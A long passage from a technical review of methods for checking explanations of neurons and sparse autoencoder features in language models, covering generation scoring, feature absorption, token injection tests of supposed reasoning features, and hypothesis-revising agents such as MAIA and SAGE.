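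In practice, the boundaries of each concept depended on GPT-3.5. When asked for 20 examples of "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", it listed "crucial" twice and ended with "forgive", which fits the explanation poorly. Hand-checking presumably removed some such cases. Vagueness may have lowered the figures somewhat, but it can't explain the errors in the table, since Thursday is clearly a day of the week and 2003 is clearly a four-digit year.

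Huang and colleagues think this vagueness is a reason to stop writing explanations in ordinary language, and suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. For example, a search pattern that matches "2000" or "2001" shows exactly which strings it covers. But a pattern for "verbs related to movement" seems hard to write, so this solution suits only some units.

Perhaps many of the neurons have no simple description, in which case better wording wouldn't help. To investigate this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of several neurons with similar explanations to predict whether a string belongs to the concept the explanations describe. F1 was 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with 16. However, 16 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations hardly helped. In a separate experiment,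 the researchers changed the neurons' activations to see whether the model's output would change accordingly, and found little evidence that the explanations identify neurons the model uses for the concept.

### Scoring explanations by the text they generate

This test uses its concept sentences for generation-based scoring, in which a language model writes text from an explanation and researchers check whether the unit responds to it. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version, Summarize and Score (SASC), which Chandan Singh and colleagues published in 2023. Its score is the average rise in activation over other text, measured in standard deviations, similar to the MAD score for generated pictures.

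Singh and colleagues tested the method on artificial units they had built to respond to a known topic, and it found the right description for 88% of them. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this figure is somewhat inflated, because the method drew its descriptions from text in the same dataset as the topics.

A mean can also hide failures. If half of the written sentences raise a unit's activation by four standard deviations and the other half have no effect, the score is two, the same as if every sentence had raised it by two. Counting the sentences that activate the unit, as Huang and colleagues do, distinguishes these cases but does not measure how strong each response is.

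In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tried generation scoring on SAE features. A model wrote 10 passages from each explanation, and the score was the number of passages that activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 explanations, the passages did not activate the feature.

EleutherAI illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of different scores with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" will still get a high correlation, because the top excerpts contain "don't stop" and "won't stop" and few random excerpts contain "stop" at all. Generation scoring can reveal the problem if the model writes something like "the bus stop", but the broad explanation will pass if the model writes only "don't stop".

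The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but it would pass because it never leads the model to write "won't stop". The explanation "poodle" could pass in the same way for neuron 162 of ResNet-18. Detecting a narrow explanation requires text chosen because it activates the feature, like the second set in the test by Huang and colleagues.

Tests on generated text can also fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, a small experiment posted on a web forum, ChatGPT split each feature's description into five parts and wrote three phrases for each part. About 35% of the features responded to all five parts, and around a third responded to none of the phrases. Many of these complete failures occurred because the feature responds to symbols such as curly braces, which ChatGPT described in words instead of typing.

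Other failures in that experiment were due to inaccurate descriptions. One feature's label was "terms related to historical and political context in Denmark", but it responded mostly to text about war, especially the German occupation. Another feature had a label about statistical terms but did not activate on regressions, correlations or p-values.

### Leaving out the explanation

When a feature stays inactive on a sentence about p-values that matches its label, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. This ambiguity matters more for an SAE feature, which may not closely match anything in the model, than for a neuron, which is part of the model. Tian and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by generating text without using an explanation.

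For each feature, the researchers collected 15 examples of text that activates it: the 10 with the highest activations and 5 others sampled at random, favoring stronger activations. Each example consisted of the activating token and the 10 tokens on each side. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write similar passages that varied in the same ways as the originals. The feature's sensitivity is the share of 10 new passages that activate it. Adding an automatic description of the feature to the prompt in early trials made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

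Tian and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped a feature if 2 million tokens of text contained fewer than 15 activating examples, or if more than 10% of the shortened examples no longer activated it. This left 2,061 features.

Of these features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability. Among them, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only 10 passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that responds to 80% of suitable text would activate on five or fewer of ten passages about 3% of the time, but on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tests. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a score of 0.2 or less.

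The filter is more likely to keep features that are common or don't need much context. Complicated features, which are probably harder to trigger reliably, are more likely to have dropped out, so low sensitivity could be more common among the untested features.

The result also depends on whether the new passages resembled the originals. Tian and colleagues checked this with human annotators, at least one of whom was also an author. An annotator saw several activating examples for a feature and one further text, without knowing where that text came from. The further text was another activating example, a passage generated for a different feature, or a passage that had failed to activate the feature.

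| Further text | Number | Annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the other examples |
| Generated passage that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one passage unrelated |
| Passage generated for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The failed passages therefore looked almost as suitable as real activating text. The difference between 79% and 83% is too small to mean anything with only 24 real examples. People can miss a property that the network detects, as Cammarata did with faint curves, so "indistinguishable" means that a reader would expect the feature to respond. Some of these features may respond reliably to something narrower that no reader noticed.

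Some of the generated passages also had less text than the originals before the token that should have activated the feature, a difference annotators were not looking for. A language model's activation at a token depends on the tokens before it. In around 30% of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature, and these passages failed more often than the others. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think that passages starting immediately with the key words may explain three of them.

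### Wider SAEs and feature absorption

Researchers often train wider SAEs, meaning SAEs with more features, to find more specific concepts. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs: between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often features are active, and appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. The filter removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the true decline is steeper if the filter mostly removes unreliable features.

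One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Text about algebra adds two patterns to the layer's activations, m for mathematics and g for algebra. The SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

- The mathematics feature has direction m, the algebra feature has direction g, and both are active.
- The algebra feature has direction m + g, and it is active alone.

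Both produce the same reconstruction of the layer, but the second uses one active feature where the first uses two. Training rewards the SAE for using few active features, so the SAE tends to learn the second. The mathematics feature then responds to geometry and calculus but not to algebra. Its top examples all concern mathematics, so they don't show that it misses algebra.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied absorption using features for the first letter of a word, because anyone can check whether a word begins with L. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found low sensitivity under the same two conditions, which is consistent with absorption causing part of the decline, but they did not measure how much.

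*A is for Absorption* also found frequent feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes two or more in a larger one. To detect it, the researchers tried to identify words beginning with a given letter using the activations of only k features. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when k rose from 1 to 2, which suggests that the L words were split between two features.

Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. If one feature responded to L at the start of names and another to L at the start of other words, each could have an accurate label and high sensitivity to text like its examples. With absorption, a feature fails to respond wherever another feature responds instead, so the only accurate label for a mathematics feature might be "mathematics except algebra, and also except prime numbers".

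How an SAE decides which features are active can also lower sensitivity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which allow only the k highest-scoring features to be active. They took texts that activate a feature, reworded them without changing the meaning, and measured how often the feature stayed active. They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. For rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the averages were as follows.

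| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell as k rose and hardly changed with width. Features that had barely made it into the top k were the most likely to become inactive after the rewording. This happened to 94.1% of those nearest the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

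This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls with width and rises when more features are active. The SAEs in the newer study are much smaller. The researchers also trained them on single tokens but averaged the model's activations over each text before measuring sensitivity. These differences alone could produce different results.

The two studies also start from different examples. Tian and colleagues mostly used the texts that activated a feature most strongly. As k rises, a new passage needs a lower score to activate the feature, so more passages do. Huang, Jiang and colleagues started from every text on which the feature was active. A larger k adds many texts on which the feature was only just active, and a slight change of wording is enough to deactivate it. If this explanation is right, measuring sensitivity separately for strongly and weakly activating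 texts should show opposite trends in the same SAE.

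## Inserting trigger words and paraphrasing text

Paraphrasing a text shows whether a unit still responds when the words change but the meaning stays the same. Researchers can also insert the original words into a text that lacks that meaning, to see whether the words alone trigger a response. They need both edits when a unit might be responding to a surface cue, such as a stock phrase, because each edit can rule out an explanation that the other leaves open.

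### Separating a word from a meaning

Suppose the top examples for an SAE feature show a model giving up on one plan and trying another, and most of them contain the word "wait". The feature could be responding to the backtracking or to the word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives two sentences that distinguish these explanations. One expresses backtracking without using "wait" ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another"), and the other uses "wait" in a request that involves no backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance").

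The table adds a sentence with both and a sentence with neither, and gives invented activations for three possible features.

| Sentence | Feature for the word "wait" | Feature for backtracking | Feature for "wait" at the start of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, the route is blocked. Let's go back." | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| "Please wait by the entrance." | 9 | 0 | 0 |
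| "Please stand by the entrance." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing "stand" to "wait" in the last sentence is a small example of token injection, in which researchers insert words associated with a unit into text that lacks the supposed concept. The edit effect is 9 for the first feature and 0 for the other two. Rewording the first sentence as the second is a paraphrase that keeps the backtracking, with an edit effect of 0 for the backtracking feature and −9 for the other two. Both edits are needed to tell all three features apart.

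### Choosing 100 candidate features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues applied both edits to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Several groups had looked for such features by comparing a model's activations on other text with its activations on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. But chain-of-thought text also has its own style, with many phrases like "First, I need to".

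Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning about many subjects and much less on other text. It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also keep responding when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

They began with the same kind of comparison as the earlier groups. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning text from either s1K, a collection of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, a collection of questions on many subjects with the reasoning written out. They took another 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They cut the passages to at most 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage.

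To compare the two groups, they used Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two averages are relative to the spread within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ s

s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. If a feature averages 26 on reasoning text and 10 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups, then d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a large effect, the groups overlap a lot. If activations followed normal distributions with equal spread, a random reasoning passage would activate the feature more than a random ordinary passage 56% of the time at d = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8.

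For each model, layer and reasoning collection, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, which cover two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning.

The top features for the two reasoning collections were mostly different. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one collection were also in the top 100 for the other. Solving a mathematics problem and answering a general question may involve different kinds of reasoning, but the overlap would also be low if many of the features responded to each collection's subject matter or phrasing.

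Wording can distinguish two groups of texts even when both contain reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares good and bad reasoning by a Llama model. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether a boxed answer appeared together gave an AUC of 0.70. A feature chosen because it separates the two groups could be responding to wording or to any of these three properties.

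### Injecting three tokens

Ma and colleagues tested the second requirement by token injection.

1. They ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them across the reasoning text, and did the same for phrases of two and three tokens.
2. They inserted three of the feature's top ten tokens into ordinary passages. The tokens went at the start, at intervals through the passage, in a comma-separated list, or in place of randomly chosen words. Other methods inserted short phrases, or a trigger token together with the tokens that often precede it. There were eight methods in all.
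3. They compared 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without it, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by whichever method gave the largest d.

The table shows the results for the 14 main configurations. Its third column combines all 1,400 selections, which include some features twice because they were selected using both reasoning collections.

| Largest d | Category | Share of all selections | Range across configurations |
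|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

In each configuration, 45% to 90% of the features shifted at least weakly. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94%.) In some cases, the inserted tokens produced a larger separation than real reasoning did. For the smaller Gemma 3 model at layer 27, the average d was 0.89 between s1K reasoning and ordinary text, but 1.47 between ordinary text with and without the inserted tokens.

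The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of features had a large shift, and 43% to 56% had at least a weak one. Llama 3.1 8B was in between, with large shifts for 26% and 37% of features on the two collections.

Chance can hardly explain the figures, even though taking the best of eight results makes false positives more likely. With 500 passages in each group, the random error in d is about 0.06. If an insertion had no effect, d would reach 0.2 less than once in a thousand tries, so eight tries would produce a false "weak" result less than 1% of the time.

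A more serious problem is that the comparison passages have nothing inserted into them. In the larger Gemma 3 model at layer 22, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features. Any three stray words there would make the opening strange and push the rest of the passage to later positions. Inserting three unrelated words in the same place would show how much of the shift comes from this disruption. The disruption seems unlikely to explain most of the large shifts, but it could explain some of the weak ones.

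### How much an inserted word explains

Inserting a word can show that it activates a feature, but not how much of the feature's usual activity comes from that word. The ranking adds to this problem because it uses the average activation per occurrence, which can favor rare tokens. A token that occurs 5 times with an average activation of 40 ranks above one that occurs 500 times with an average of 30, although the second contributes 75 times as much activation in total.

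Ma and colleagues also measured the share of each feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. For the smaller Gemma 3 model at layer 17, with s1K as the reasoning text, the median share was only 27%. Yet 90% of these features had at least a weak shift after an insertion, and 58% had a large one. Many of them apparently respond to a few trigger words but also to much else.

The results for activation levels are similarly mixed. At layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on s1K reasoning. The researchers conclude that the insertion raises activation to the level seen in real reasoning. However, a few very active features can dominate an average. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion raised the median little more than a third of the way to its level on s1K reasoning. This configuration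 also had the fewest token-driven features, and the remaining gap may be smaller in other configurations.

The "weakly token-driven" category is the hardest to interpret. At d = 0.2, an inserted passage would activate a feature more strongly than an untouched one only 56% of the time under the normal assumption. Ma and colleagues still counted these features as token-sensitive and sent only the context-dependent ones to the next stage. This could have excluded a feature that tracked reasoning well but also responded slightly to "therefore". About 18% of the selections were weakly token-driven, and running some of them through the second stage would show whether any should have been kept.

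### Counterexamples written by a language model

A feature can pass the insertion test because its trigger is too long for the test to insert. Feature 13167 of the smaller Gemma 3 model responds to the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". The phrase has five tokens if the comma counts as one, but the injection methods insert at most three consecutive tokens, so the feature passed the test and was classified as context-dependent.

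In the second stage, the language model Gemini 3 Pro looked for such patterns. It received a feature's trigger tokens and some strongly activating passages, with the activation at each token, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis and should activate the feature. It counts as a false positive if activation exceeds 50% of the feature's maximum on the reasoning text.
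- Paraphrases of the most activating reasoning passages that keep the meaning but avoid the hypothesized pattern. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if activation stays below 5% of the same maximum.

For a feature with a maximum activation of 100, a false positive needs an activation above 50, and a false negative needs an activation below 5. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

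In the January version of the paper, the false negatives were new reasoning texts in a different style. Paraphrases are a better test. A feature for arithmetic might stay inactive on a new logical proof because the proof contains no arithmetic, but a paraphrase of an arithmetic problem keeps the arithmetic.

Feature 1123, also from the smaller Gemma 3 model, illustrates the procedure. One of the passages that activate it most explains that a problem calls for subtraction because Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. Gemini hypothesized that the feature detects a first-person template with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The false positives included "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively stocked the break room". One false negative described the same stickers and subtraction without "I" or "first", and the feature did not respond to it.

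The researchers examined 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations, taking at most 20 from each. None qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. None of the 117 features they examined from the other three models qualified either.

### Testing the counterexamples

Three counterexamples of each kind are enough to fail a feature, and Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, so a feature could fail after behaving correctly on 94% of them. But 75% of features needed no more than two rounds, according to an appendix that counts 153 features instead of 248. For those features, at least 30% of the texts of each kind were counterexamples, which is too many to dismiss as rare exceptions. Three features reached the limit of ten rounds.

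It matters more whether the texts really are counterexamples, and the ones for feature 444 are convincing. Gemini's interpretation was that this feature responds to nouns such as "problem" and "process". The feature activated on a passage with no reasoning, about an editor who circles a sentence in red, but it did not activate on a clear example of reasoning, a step-by-step subtraction of 27 from 100.

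Other examples are doubtful. In one false positive for feature 4510, someone hiding from guards needs to move quietly to a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. This is a plan, and Ma and colleagues include deliberative planning in their definition of reasoning. Some paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning along with the style. In one passage that activates feature 1123, the writer decides how to approach a question about recent AI research. The corresponding false negative only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation should stay inactive on it.

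Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so an error about what counts as reasoning could affect both. An independent check could use annotators who don't know where the texts came from, as Tian and colleagues did. The annotators would mark which texts contain reasoning, and the researchers would count only the counterexamples the annotators confirmed.

The same search should also be run on features for uncontroversial concepts, such as cooking or the German language, to show how often it fails a feature whose label most people accept. Tian and colleagues found that SAE features often miss suitable text even when their labels are simple, so a capable model with ten rounds might find counterexamples to nearly all of them. If the search also failed nearly all the uncontroversial features, the result of zero out of 248 would reflect SAE features in general more than reasoning.

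### When the cue belongs to the reasoning

All of this assumes that words like "wait" are separate from the reasoning they accompany. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, one of the papers that proposed reasoning features, instead hypothesizes that these words correspond to moments of reasoning inside the model, because reasoning models consistently use vocabulary associated with human reasoning. It introduces ReasonScore to find the features active at those moments. Under this hypothesis, a reasoning feature is expected to respond to "wait", so that response doesn't count against it.

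Ma and colleagues tested an SAE from that work but chose features by Cohen's d, so their results may not cover the features that ReasonScore selects. The team behind the earlier paper does not seem to have published a reply. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein had supported their own reasoning features with different evidence. They copied features from a run with chain-of-thought into a run without it, which made the answer more probable. This concerns a feature's effect on the output, which could occur even if a single word activates the feature.

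Token injection cannot easily distinguish a feature that responds to a word alone from one that responds to what the word suggests will follow. When a passage starts with "Wait", a correction is a reasonable prediction. A feature that represents "a correction is coming" would then activate correctly, given the text so far, but would still fail the test. Sentences like "Please wait by the entrance" make a fairer test because "wait" cannot begin a correction there. If a feature responds equally to both uses of "wait", the word alone is the better explanation.

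Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, but they argue that a difference in activation between two collections of text cannot show which part a feature responds to. That seems right, and it holds even if some of their 248 verdicts are wrong.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. It treats the model's activations during reasoning as the sum of a recurring cue, which always points in the same direction, and everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, which is spread evenly over many directions. A common penalty keeps the number of active SAE features low by reducing every feature's activation by a fixed amount and setting the smallest ones to zero.

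Suppose the cue has size 1 along its own direction, and the varying part has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, so it is about 0.1 along each. If the penalty reduces every component by 0.3, the cue survives at 0.7, but a component of the varying part survives only if it is at least three times its typical size. Measured by squared size, the SAE keeps 49% of the cue and about 0.04% of the varying part. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, have a similar problem because they can keep less of the varying part when it is spread over more directions.

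This differs from feature absorption, because no other feature takes over what is lost.

The argument assumes that reasoning, apart from its cues, is spread evenly over many directions. If backtracking had a stable direction, the same calculation would predict that an SAE keeps it. The mathematics therefore explains how an SAE could keep only the cues, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and say it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

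### Reasoning spread over features or over text

If the calculation is right, the missing information about reasoning may still be in the model, spread over so many features that no single one tracks it. Testing one feature at a time would then reject every feature, even if a combination tracked reasoning well. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out this possibility, or features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. When they amplified three features, test scores stayed level or fell, though this tests how the features affect the output rather than what they respond to.

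Reasoning might also be spread over stretches of text. A decision to abandon a plan, for example, can take several sentences, but standard SAEs process each token separately. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) compares token-level features with features learned from whole reasoning steps. Token-level features predicted most properties of a step about as poorly as simple statistical guesses, and step-level features did better.

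To test for reasoning features, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two token-level SAEs for the same layer of a Qwen model. In each SAE, they chose one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and fixed its threshold in advance. They then tested each feature on passages with only the cue words removed and on passages with only the reasoning removed.

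With the cue words removed, the best passage-level feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected fewer than 5%. This suggests that a single feature need not fail the paraphrase test. Averaging probably accounts for part of the improvement, since one "wait" is only a small part of a 64-token average. The averaged features may also rely on the subject of a passage, which removing the cue words doesn't change.

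The combined results are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free reasoning on which a feature activates and the share of cue-only text on which it stays inactive. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of one passage-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never activates would score 50%, from 0% on the reasoning and 100% on the cue-only text. The token-level features did worse than this baseline, and those passage-level features did only moderately better.

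## Language-model agents that revise a hypothesis after each test

A test that disproves a label doesn't establish what the unit does respond to, but it often gives a clue. If a feature labelled "negative contractions" stays inactive on "won't", a better label has to exclude "won't". Several groups have automated such corrections with agents, which are language models that can call tools and choose their next step from the results. Ma, Liang and colleagues also had Gemini write repeated rounds of tests, but mainly to check whether a feature deserved the label "reasoning". The agents in this section keep revising the label until it fits.

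### The loop

An ideal version has six steps.

1. Propose. The agent reads the unit's top examples and writes several hypotheses that could explain them.
2. Choose a test. It writes an input on which the hypotheses make different predictions.
3. Measure. A program runs the input through the network and returns the unit's activation.
4. Update. The agent keeps the hypotheses that predicted the result, narrows or widens those that were partly right, and drops the rest.
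5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one hypothesis is left or the budget runs out.
6. Check the remaining hypothesis on new inputs that played no part in the revisions.

Suppose all the top examples for a feature contain "can't". The table shows what three hypotheses predict.

| Sentence | "Negative contractions" | "The word can't" | "Being unable to do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't go." | Active | Active | Active |
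| "I won't go." | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "I'm unable to go." | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The first sentence cannot separate the hypotheses. The other two are discriminating tests, and together they are enough to tell all three apart.

### GPT-4's revisions and MAIA

Bills and colleagues tried a simple version of the loop in 2023. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron, then revised the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. According to OpenAI's shorter account, which doesn't give the size of the increase, this raised the explanations' scores. The scores barely penalise overly broad explanations, so they may understate how much the revisions improved them.

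A year later, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied the idea to image models. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA writes short Python programs that can fetch the 15 images that activate a unit most, generate new pictures with Stable Diffusion, edit pictures according to an instruction, and measure the unit's activation on the results. For example, it can replace a dog with a lion and compare the two activations.

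The researchers compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN, which only describes the images that most activate a unit, on 100 units from each of three networks. GPT-4 wrote image prompts from the competing labels, and a second copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that best fit each label. The table gives the average activation on the images generated from these prompts. Its last column, calculated from the layer-by-layer results, shows how much of MAIA's lead came from a single late layer.

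| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Share of the lead from one late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 99% |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 78% |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 88% |

In most early and middle layers, MAIA did about as well as MILAN. Units there often respond to textures and simple shapes, which are hard to specify in a prompt for an image generator.

GPT-4V is also a much more capable model than MILAN, so experiments cannot account for all of the lead. A fairer comparison restricts MAIA to top images. On a quarter of the units, this version scored 3.53 for ResNet-152, 1.48 for DINO and 2.34 for CLIP. With pictures from Stable Diffusion, the scores were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62, so generated pictures made almost no difference for ResNet-152 and a large one for CLIP. Human experts with the same tools scored 4.15, 1.97 and 3.29 on these units.

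Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels were known. Some respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges thought MAIA's label matched the correct one better than MILAN's did in 73% of comparisons, and better than a human expert's did in 53%.

### Searching for sentences that almost fit

Test sentences can also come from a large collection of real text, but random sentences seldom reveal that a label such as "the years 2000 and 2001" is too broad. If a feature labelled "negative contractions" responds only to "can't", and 2% of sentences contain some other negative contraction, ten random sentences have about an 18% chance of including such a sentence.

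In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore choose negative examples, the sentences that should leave the feature inactive, for their similarity to sentences that activate it. If half of the sentences closest to "I can't go" contained "won't" or "don't", a sample of ten would almost certainly reveal the problem. They report that close negatives falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also split each explanation into components and refine it through a tree of revisions, which helps when a feature responds to several unrelated things.

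Close negatives can only show that a label is too broad. If the feature also responded to "cannot", the label "can't" would be too narrow, and testing more sentences that don't activate the feature wouldn't show this.

### SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for features in language models. It starts from a feature's ten top texts on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatic labels. GPT-5 writes four explanations and a test text for each, and the system measures the feature's activation on the text. GPT-5 then chooses one of four outcomes:

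- Accept the explanation, if activation is strong and matches the prediction.
- Reject it, if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it, if the result matches in part, and write a new test for the refined version.
- "Refute", which despite its name keeps the explanation and tries a different text to find out why the expected response did not occur.

At the end, GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations into one description, so a feature with several unrelated triggers can get a description with several parts. One feature in Qwen3-4B responds to "amnesty", and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

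For feature 24625 in layer 23 of the same model, an explanation based only on the texts that activated it most was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the feature had zero activation on both. The final description covers only the ending of "can't". Testing "cannot" and "unable to" would show whether the meaning of "can't" affects the activation.

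In another case, the starting label for a Gemma 2 2B feature mentioned multithreading, where a program runs several tasks at once, and especially "lock-related constructs". In code, a lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at the same time. The feature activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door", "unlock" and "Sherlock".

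Han and colleagues present this as a correction of a vague label, but the original label was already about multithreading, so the door sentence doesn't contradict it. The sentence does rule out the rival hypothesis that the feature responds to the letters "lock". A plain English sentence about two programs waiting for the same lock would test the new label better, because it would separate code from the idea the code expresses.

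Several other descriptions changed from a topic to a specific string. A feature first described as "terrestrial, land-based contexts" turned out to respond to the word "terrestrial" and its fragment "restrial". Another, first described as a feature for Java exceptions, responded mainly to the string "IllegalArgument".

### What SAGE gained

Han and colleagues tested ten random features in each of four layers of three models, 120 features in all. They had GPT-5 write the comparison labels from top texts too, so a stronger explainer doesn't account for the difference. They report two measures:

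generative accuracy = share of newly written sentences that raise the feature above half of its highest activation in the top texts

predictive accuracy = correlation between real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation

| Model and layer | Generative accuracy, top texts only | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, top texts only | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
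|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
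| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve settings, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Each setting's accuracy is based on only ten features, so one feature going from complete failure to complete success adds 0.10. At least six features must have improved to produce the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, while one feature could account for most of the rise from 0.12 to 0.23 in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B.

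Like other scores based on generated text, generative accuracy does not reveal whether a label is too narrow. Replacing "negative contractions" with "can't" would raise it just as much even if the feature also responded to something the new label leaves out. Predictive accuracy is more likely to reveal such an omission, but in Qwen3-4B it rose only from an average of 0.66 to 0.68. Some of that model's gain in generative accuracy may therefore come from narrower labels, with little improvement in coverage.

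In layers 11 and 23 of Qwen3-4B, about three quarters of the sentences still failed after all the revisions. The threshold may be part of the reason, because a feature that responds moderately to ordinary sentences can fail to reach half of its record activation even when the label is right. SAGE's description of the "can't" feature, for example, mentions only "moderate activations". Another possible reason is that many features in these layers have no short description.

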